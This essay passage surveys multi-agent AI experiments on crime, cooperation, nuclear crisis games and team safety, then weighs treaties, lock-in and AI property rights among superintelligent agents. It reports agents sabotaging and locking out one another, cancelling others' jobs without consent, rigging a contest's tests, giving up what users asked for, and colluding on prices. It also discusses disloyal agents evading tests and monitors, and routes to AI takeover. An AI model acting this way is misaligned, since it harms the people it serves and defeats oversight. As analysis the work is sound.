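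The totals also depend on how long a town lasted. The Gemini town had nearly four times as many crimes in total as the Grok town, but both had about 46 a day. The GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime but died out because its agents neglected to do what they needed to survive. Only the Claude town stayed peaceful and kept its population. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 percent of those votes were in favour. Emergence AI calls this a rubber stamp, and a town that approves nearly everything would have little protection against a bad proposal.

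Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town but none in their own. Emergence AI suggests that they learned bad habits from their neighbours, but doesn't claim to have shown this. The Claude agents might also have been retaliating, or struggling to survive among thieves. The company's suggestion that mixing models may limit runaway disorder is weaker, because crime in the mixed town levelled off when seven agents died, leaving only three.

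### One agent for everyone, or one each?

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether a single agent in charge does better than a group of agents, which the towns don't show. In each of its 77 scenarios, several people wanted more from a shared resource than it could provide. In one arrangement, a single agent served everyone. In another, each person had their own agent, and the agents could message one another. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings.

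| Setting | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers submitting fixes before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients at a fully booked clinic | Patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, groups shared a food order or a booking, and one person made a special request. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

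Few of these failures came from open conflict. In the computing task, many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen, so the larger teams had fewer active agents in total. In the group orders, the request nearly always reached the agent placing the order, but that agent often checked out before reading it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 percent of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46 percent of reruns without the rule.

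GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A run can therefore have a high total score even when its agents behave in ways that might start a war among more powerful agents.

The single agent resembles a singleton, or the joint successor that Dai expects AIs to build, so these results are some evidence for the advantages of merging. But separate agents don't always do worse. At the clinic, the Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 71 to 95 percent when every agent was told to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. That was higher than the single agent's rate, though the single agent had no such instructions. The agents on the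 teams could already do the task, but without the instructions they often chose to do something else.

### Whose job is it to notice?

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied groups with a common goal. One agent managed eight programmer agents, all running on the same Claude model. Lee and colleagues wouldn't call such a team a society, but a society could fail in the same way if every member left safety to someone else.

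In the main task, the team built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95 percent target meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient. The budget allowed only 14 treatments, so the agents had to decide how far to put safety ahead of savings.

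Teams chose savings more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies.

| Measure | Did it close the gap in the sepsis task? |
|---|---|
| Agents review one another's work, with or without a focus on safety | No |
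| Every programmer is told to take responsibility for safety | No |
| Programmers must report concerns to the manager | No |
| A group chat | Partly, with two models |
| The manager writes a safety specification | Slightly and unreliably |
| One programmer becomes safety lead and may change anyone's work | Yes, with three of the five models |
| A safety lead and a written specification together | Yes, with all five models |

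Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves it to the others to act. Team members tested the complete system less often, and were less likely to fix a danger they had noticed if it lay outside their own part. Averaged across models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it. Diffusion of responsibility explained less in a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. In that task, it consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

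The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face may be a real example. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

A treaty among superintelligent agents would also need someone to watch for violations, and making every agent responsible for this might not be enough. But a safety lead who can change anyone's work has power over the whole team, and agents that distrusted one another might refuse to give any member that much power.

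### Which arrangements make selfish agents cooperate?

The members of those teams had no reason to cheat one another. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (*CoopEval*, 2026) told six language models to maximise their own points in four games where a player can gain by cheating, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. When they played a game once with no special arrangement, the newer models almost always cheated. The oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

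In Tewolde and colleagues' own tests on this benchmark, the newer models defected whether or not they reasoned before answering. Glass summarises the benchmark as finding that stronger reasoners defect more readily, but Tewolde and colleagues report that result from earlier studies.

The researchers then added arrangements that can, in theory, make full cooperation an equilibrium. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after simulated selection for higher payoffs.

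| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, whose recent record is visible | 0.32 | Not tested |
| The same, plus the records of their past partners | 0.23 | Not tested |
| A mediator that plays for anyone who delegates to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

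The wide differences support Clifton's point that agents can fail to reach a good equilibrium even when one exists. Reputation worked especially badly. An agent that punishes a cheat by defecting gets a defection on its own record, so its next partner may punish it in turn. In these games, when a partner had defected in the previous round, the models defected against it 80 to 100 percent of the time.

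Selection increased cooperation where an arrangement rewarded it and reduced it where there was no arrangement. Competition may therefore be less dangerous if the agents can set up good institutions first. But the experimenters enforced the contracts and made sure the mediator did what it had announced, and superintelligent agents might have nobody to do this. Repeated play worked well without any enforcement, even though a game lasted only five rounds on average, so it is more relevant to a world without a common authority.

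### Nuclear crises and turf wars

In Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, language models led two rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes an accident replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

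GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash all used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only 25 percent of the time. The models could make eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to complete surrender, but never chose any.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in the four games without a deadline and lost them all. In the eight games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six. As in the repeated arms game, restraint is worth less when few rounds remain. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

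Payne's game had a winner every time, which gave the models little reason to seek a settlement. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict that was easier to settle. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another.

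Across 120 runs per model, most conflicts between copies of the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. Between copies of the newer Mythos 5, 98 percent of conflicts ended in a truce. Sometimes one Mythos agent locked the others out, then restored their access and made peace, which was possible because a lockout, unlike a deletion, can be reversed.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. One agent privately looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losers avoided conflict by giving up their own versions, which their users had asked for, so agents may reach agreement by sacrificing the interests of the people they serve. In another of Anthropic's experiments, competing sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Sellers without one still matched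 one another's prices to the penny by using a public listings board.

### A village on the open internet

The AI Village runs agents on the real internet for much longer. According to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, each agent has its own computer, and they all share a group chat. The organisers give them a new goal every one to four weeks. Over nine months, the agents pursued 16 goals, and by the end 11 of them were running at once for four hours each weekday. In the first 30 days, four agents raised $2,000 for charity, according to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*.

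Ordinary computer problems caused much of the trouble. In November 2025, the agents had spent 11 days trying to create a popular puzzle game, mostly dealing with software bugs and login problems, according to an AI-written summary on AI Digest's website. When the goal was to empty its inbox, Gemini 3 Pro archived every message at once. While playing chess, it seemed to think that a tired human who needed coffee was operating its computer.

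The village shows that a group of agents can keep working together for months. It provides little evidence about whether they could avoid conflict without help, because they usually had a common goal and little to fight over, and the organisers could change the goal or replace a model.

### Do stronger models form steadier societies?

Stronger models seem better at settling disputes, as the truces among Mythos 5 agents suggest. They may also be better at pooling what they know. Anthropic had groups of four agents make decisions, such as whom to hire. It gave each agent a different set of facts, and the facts common to all four pointed to the wrong answer. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right answer about 85 percent of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

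More capable models don't always make better teams. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between teams and single agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, but the smallest in the news task, at 3 percentage points. In the clinic scenarios where information arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol had the highest single-agent success rate, at 93 percent, but also the largest gap, with its team at 57 percent. A more capable model does better alone, so the gap can grow even while the team improves.

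Stronger models sometimes avoid conflict by working separately. When Anthropic had up to 80 agents build a computer game together, its older models got in one another's way and abandoned much of their work. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview finished most of theirs, mainly by staying out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and finished most of what it started. Working separately is a reasonable way to avoid conflict when there is room for everyone, but it wouldn't help agents that all need the same resource, such as a power station.

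CoopEval suggests that the effect of capability depends on the rules. GPT-4o was the most willing to cooperate when cooperation wasn't rewarded, but did worst under contracts and mediators because it used them badly. The newer models defected when that benefited them and cooperated when the rules made cooperation beneficial. Good rules might therefore make the difference between a very stable society of highly capable agents and a very unstable one.

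### Does it help to mix models?

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake at the same time. Anthropic found that 18 of 30 identical agents independently gave a branch of a software project the same name. In another experiment, identical agents competing for a limited service flooded it with 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117. Ezaki and colleagues saw the same crowding when every copy of a model chose the same server. A population of different models should be less prone to this crowding.

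But Payne's crises suggest that different models may also find it harder to understand one another. In a dispute over an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 didn't go beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, while Claude and Gemini threatened a full nuclear strike and finished in 16. But in a different crisis, two copies of Claude were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game ended on the seventh, so which models are involved seems to matter more than whether they are the same.

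Emergence World had only one mixed town, so it can't separate the effect of variety among models from the effect of having a few violent neighbours. To do that, Emergence AI would need to test many mixtures, including some of only models that were peaceful on their own.

### Would superintelligent agents behave like this?

The experiments are far too short to show long-term stability. Even if the Claude town had a 4.5 percent chance of collapsing every day, it would have about an even chance of lasting 15 days.

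Another problem is that a language model playing a national leader may write what it thinks such a leader would say in a dramatic story. Payne finds that the models reason much like Cold War strategists such as Thomas Schelling, but the models were probably trained on those strategists' books, so the similarity is weak evidence that the strategists' theories apply to every intelligent agent. Tewolde and colleagues similarly suspect that models played the Prisoner's Dilemma especially well partly because it appears so often in the training data.

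Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that developers will probably train agents together rather than keep relying mainly on clever prompts to coordinate them. This training could teach agents to read their messages before acting and to check the whole system for danger. It could also teach them to collude, or make them spiteful if developers rewarded them for beating one another.

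Failures that better skills would fix, such as ordering dinner before reading a message, are the least likely to carry over to superintelligent agents. Failures that come from incentives are more likely to persist. A superintelligent agent would still have less reason to keep a promise in the last round, and copies of it could still all make the same choice. Diffusion of responsibility could disappear with better training, or it could persist if the agents learned to stay strictly within their assigned roles.

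These experiments differ most from a society of superintelligent agents in what the agents could do. People decided how the agents got energy, which weapons existed and whether contracts were binding. The agents couldn't copy themselves, merge, or prove what code they were running, so the experiments left the strongest arguments for peace, and many of the arguments against it, largely untested. A more informative experiment would let the agents write and enforce their own contracts, then give one agent enough power to break those contracts.

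## Could rules keep the society stable for a very long time?

Agents that could write and enforce their own contracts would still have to keep them working as the world changed. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AI could preserve rules for far longer than any human institution has. Once AI can do every task as well and as cheaply as a human, they think, people could build an institution that would pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. This would be lock-in, where values or rules are very hard to change for a very long time. They argue that such an institution is feasible, but say much less about whether anyone would build one.

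To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need to keep its yearly risk of failure to about one in 1.4 million. It would have to preserve its rules, make sure its agents carried them out faithfully, and stop anything from disrupting it.

### Preserving the rules

Written laws can survive for thousands of years, but the people who wrote them will no longer be alive to explain how to apply them to a new invention. An AI institution could store whole minds that understood its rules and consult them about new cases.

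Digital storage introduces errors, but an institution can correct them by comparing several copies. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1 percent chance of changing in a year, and the institution restores every copy to the majority version at the end of the year. The majority is wrong about once in 3,400 years with three copies, once in 100,000 years with five, and once in 2 billion years with eleven. The same method works for computation if several machines perform each step and the institution uses the most common result.

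This works only if the errors are independent. A fire can destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would spread its copies across the Earth and eventually other planets. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then erase them all.

### Carrying them out

Even if an institution keeps perfect records, its agents might not stay faithful, because they have to keep learning to do their jobs and what they learn might change their goals. For important decisions, Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting up several fresh copies of the original mind, giving each the facts in a different order, and letting them compare their conclusions. The institution could frequently reset agents that do everyday work to a state it has already tested. If a job needs a long memory, less experienced copies could supervise the agent that does it.

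The institution could also test its agents in simulated crises. But a disloyal agent might wait to betray the institution until it saw a signal that the testers can't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor. To catch such an agent, the testers would have to read its thoughts or supervise it closely whenever something unprecedented happened.

Finnveden and colleagues are less certain of this step than of the other two. The tests are most reliable when the testers are at least as capable as the agent they are testing, which is easy to arrange if the institution stops improving its AI. Superintelligent agents that kept improving would have to rely on weaker inspectors, perhaps many working together. An institution that was very afraid of drift could ban arguments that cause it, or stop all progress in philosophy and technology. They are especially confident that a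 society could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so while completely stagnant.

### Preventing disruption

An asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption threatens humanity mainly by blocking sunlight for several years, which an AI civilisation with nuclear power could survive. The remaining threat is deliberate attack. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution begins with uncontested military and economic power. It would then have enough resources to have a loyal AI watch every person or agent it didn't trust, though it might only need to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

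They also consider why governments have changed in the past.

| Cause of change | Example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | A world government, which would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese policy | AI agents that don't age |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Discovering all the important technologies, or being too dominant for a new one to matter |
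| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup | Loyal AI agents in place of soldiers and officials |

Removing ageing may matter less than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. They don't rule out a threat from an alien civilisation, which might be as strong as the institution, although contact is probably billions of years away. They are also unsure about computer security, because one flaw might do worldwide damage if power were very centralised.

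Much of this argument does not apply in a multipolar world, where every agent has foreign rivals and a new weapon can still change which of them is strongest. The argument is good evidence that a singleton could last, but a society of many agents would need some other way to prevent disruption.

### Could a treaty do the same job?

An unbreakable treaty can itself be a singleton, so many agents might get the stability that Finnveden and colleagues describe while keeping their separate goals. They suggest that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems committed to a compromise and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly says that advanced AI could make indefinitely binding commitments possible.

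A treaty among independent agents is harder to maintain than a single institution, because an institution can outvote or reset a copy that drifts, and independent agents can't do that to one another. Suppose each of 20 agents has a one-in-a-million chance each year of deciding to break the treaty. On average, one of them would do so about every 50,000 years, so a treaty meant to last a million years would have to survive about 20 violations as well as deter others.

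The agents would first need to interpret the rules in the same way. If a treaty banned weapons, for example, they might disagree about whether the ban covered a giant mirror that collects sunlight but could also burn a rival's machines. Finnveden and colleagues favour a central interpreter, because agents that each interpreted the rules for themselves could gradually come into conflict. But everything would then depend on that interpreter. Several interpreters could reduce this danger by settling their differences before anyone acted on their ruling.

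The agents would also have to monitor one another. A monitor much less capable than the agent it watches may not understand what that agent is doing, so the treaty would have to limit the agents' improvements or upgrade the monitors at the same pace. Conditional programs might help the agents keep their promises, but someone would still have to look for hidden machines.

Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* discusses "treaty bots", AI enforcers that the parties to an agreement design together. As in the warhead-inspection contest, one party might hide a flaw in the code that a less capable party might be unable to find. The enforcer must also be strong enough to punish violators but not strong enough to rule everyone else. Suppose 20 agents each have 1 unit of strength and give the enforcer a tenth of it. The enforcer then has 2 units and each agent has 0.9, so it can defeat any two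 violators but not three together. All 20 agents together could easily defeat the enforcer, but if someone corrupts it, it needs only nine allies among them to outmatch the other eleven, by 10.1 units to 9.9.

The agents could regularly reset the enforcer to a version they had all inspected. They could also have one system detect violations, another judge them and a third punish violators. Hobbes would object that these systems might disagree and paralyse the government. That risk seems worth taking for slow disputes over resources, but paralysis would be dangerous if a violator could win a war within minutes.

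### Peace through trade

Rules might last longer if the agents gained something from them every day. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages would reduce the risk of war between AIs and humans. A contract not to fight would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary contracts, such as one to trade computing power for a new vaccine, and a long series of these could be worth more than a war.

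In Salib and Goldstein's model, a side that attacks an unprepared opponent gets a payoff of 5,000, and each side gets 1,000 if both attack. Without trade, each gets 3,000 if neither attacks, so each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A trade earns each side only 3, but after 1,667 trades each has earned more than 5,000. Peace is then an equilibrium, but so is mutual attack, so each side needs a reason to expect the other not to attack. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights could provide one. They expect a simple right not to be deleted to work less well, because it leaves the side that grants it worse off, and that side might later take it away.

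They leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally only require more trades. That is true only if the agents are very patient. By the formula used for the arms game, endless trade is worth more than 5,000 only if they value each round at more than 0.9994 times the one before. Agents that trade every second could easily be that patient, but a 0.1 percent chance of the relationship ending in each round would still make attacking the better choice.

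Salib and Goldstein expect trade to remain useful even if AIs become better than humans at everything. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She is better off paying a slower accountant $300, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay humans to maintain its servers. But if it were short of energy, which humans also need, it might prefer to take all the energy and let them starve.

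Trade is a weaker source of peace among AIs than between AIs and humans, because superintelligent agents all need chips and energy, and each could use a rival's supply to run more copies of itself. They would still gain from trade if they had different knowledge or skills that took a long time to copy. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace, but all of it comes from humans, who can't copy themselves. In one experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

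### Would the strong protect the weak?

Assadi thinks property rights could protect even owners who have nothing useful to sell. For example, the property in Alaska, excluding what the federal government owns, is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it, and Alaska couldn't stop them. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because nobody would then trust property rights anywhere in the country, and the economy would collapse. An AI that helped take humans' property would likewise have to worry that its own might be taken next.

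The objection is that the strong could respect one another's property without respecting anyone else's. Human owners have secure rights to land that was once orangutan forest, and slave societies often protected slaveholders' property well. The fifteen agents in the earlier coalition model likewise removed five others and then left one another alone.

Assadi recognises this problem and identifies three rules that could replace general property rights: one dominant agent owns everything, only agents with superhuman skill at coordination have rights, or only AIs have rights. The British colonisation of Tasmania is Assadi's most plausible example of a total seizure that made sense for the people who carried it out. The colonists had far better technology, and the Tasmanians had no authorities the colonists could negotiate with. Assadi thinks such a seizure is less likely if many kinds of AI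 develop gradually and join the same economy as humans.

Strong agents have more reason to protect weaker ones when no obvious gap in ability separates them. If 20 agents differ only slightly in ability, the fifteenth most capable has good reason to worry if the twentieth is excluded, because it could be next. But if ten are a thousand times as capable as the other ten, the stronger group can exclude the weaker one without making its own members feel much less safe. A treaty could better protect weaker agents by giving them resources they could destroy if anyone tried to take them, though this would also make accidents more dangerous.

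*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving each AI an inalienable right to its own code and the computing power it needs to exist. It argues that this would protect AIs from one another and stop any single AI from seeking domination. The right would give AIs a reason to resist one that tried to rule them, but it wouldn't make them strong enough to succeed. It could also make the treaty harder to enforce, because the other AIs couldn't punish a violator by taking away the machines it needed to survive.

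### Limits on power

The agents could try to prevent anyone from becoming strong enough to ignore the rules. Suppose ten equal agents agree that none may own more than a tenth of the world's computing power. One of them then doubles the efficiency of its software every year while the others' efficiency stays the same. After four years it has 64 percent of their combined effective computing power without buying any more chips.

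The agents could limit total capability instead, but they would need a way to measure it, and each would have a reason to get better at whatever the measure left out. An agent could also register copies of itself as independent agents, each with its own allowance. Limits on hardware are easier to check than limits on software and alliances, but may matter less.

Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a full right to privacy or the right to copy themselves freely. They suggest banning AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence. AIs might also have to record how they used their computing power and share copies of their code with regulators. Superintelligent agents could put similar terms in a treaty, with other agents as the overseers.

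Salib and Goldstein would base penalties on how much a violation helped the violator towards becoming ungovernable. Penalties based on damage wouldn't work, because secretly preparing to take over may do no damage until it is too late. Suppose taking over is worth 5,000 to an agent, and a secret upgrade raises its chance of success by one percentage point. The upgrade is then worth 50. If inspectors catch one violation in five, and the violator keeps the benefit even when caught, the penalty has to exceed 250 to deter the upgrade.

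Another approach is to strengthen the other agents instead of holding the leader back. Salib and Goldstein suggest this for humans, who could invest in defences and in skills that AIs would pay for. Among superintelligent agents, a treaty might require the leader to share any invention that put it too far ahead. This would preserve the balance of power without stopping progress, but it would give the leader less reason to invent and more reason to hide its inventions.

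### What developers have agreed so far

Current guidance addresses a much smaller problem. A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. One is "multi-agent stability", which means resilience against failures caused by interactions between agents, such as feedback loops and errors that spread from one agent to the next.

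It recommends that developers set rules for how agents delegate tasks and share information, and work out how errors could spread, build up or affect several agents at once. It also recommends that companies that deploy agents stay within those rules and test groups of agents together, even if each one seems safe alone. Developers and deployers share responsibility for controls that cover the whole system. Examples in the companion report include limiting how many agents can run at once and keeping their working memories separate.

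These are sensible precautions, and some might have prevented failures like those in the experiments with current agents. But they are designed for agents that people control and can switch off. The companion report doesn't cover agents that work exactly as their designers intended and pursue harmful goals effectively. It also describes multi-agent stability as one of the least developed principles, and offers almost no guidance on how agents without a common authority could keep a treaty for a century, let alone a million years.

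### The case for firm rules

Changing the rules afterwards can't undo some mistakes, such as allowing a weapon that one agent then uses to destroy all the others. A ban on such weapons should therefore be very hard to repeal, even if most agents temporarily believe they no longer need it.

Rules that are easy to change may also become permanent by accident. Suppose the agents can rewrite their treaty once a decade, with a 1 percent chance each time of adopting bad terms that forbid further changes. Over a thousand years, the chance that they lock themselves in is 63 percent. Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that any society with a fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave will eventually enter one. To keep its choices open, a society may need at least a firm rule that nobody can abolish the right to make changes.

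Lock-in might happen this century. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill expects this century's events to settle about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, mostly in ways that don't involve human extinction or an AI takeover. He isn't confident that such events will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to be worth preparing for.

### The case for rules that can change

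Firm rules preserve the mistakes of the people or agents who write them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) considers what would have happened if developers had trained powerful AI systems on the values of the 1960s, when many people would have seen nothing wrong with the result. Superintelligent agents might make fewer moral mistakes than humans, but much less capable predecessors could write the first version of their treaty. An institution that banned dangerous arguments to prevent drift would also ban the arguments that could show it was wrong.

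Agents may also be more likely to break rules that they can't change. If a new energy source makes a treaty's division of resources absurd, agents that can't amend the treaty have to put up with it or violate it. Permanent terms also raise the stakes of the first negotiation, because a bad deal would last forever. When countries founded Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, they began with interim agreements. They started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and these came into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

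Finnveden and colleagues suggest designing an institution that only a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection, could change. The institution could also gradually become harder to change as its members grew more confident about what they wanted. The difficulty is deciding how much agreement a change should need.

Suppose each of 20 agents has a 90 percent chance of supporting a good amendment and a 50 percent chance of supporting a bad one, and they decide independently. If all 20 must agree, only 12 percent of good amendments and about one in a million bad ones pass. If 15 votes are enough, 99 percent of good amendments and 2 percent of bad ones pass. Under the 15-vote rule, at least one bad amendment has an even chance of passing after about 33 bad proposals. That rule would be much more dangerous if the agents were copies that all voted the same way.

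The lower threshold makes sense for decisions that the agents could reverse at the next vote, such as how to share electricity. Unanimity is better for decisions they could never reverse, such as allowing a weapon that could destroy them all or ending the right to amend the treaty. The agents would have to agree in advance which decisions need unanimity, since anyone who could reclassify a decision could get around that requirement.
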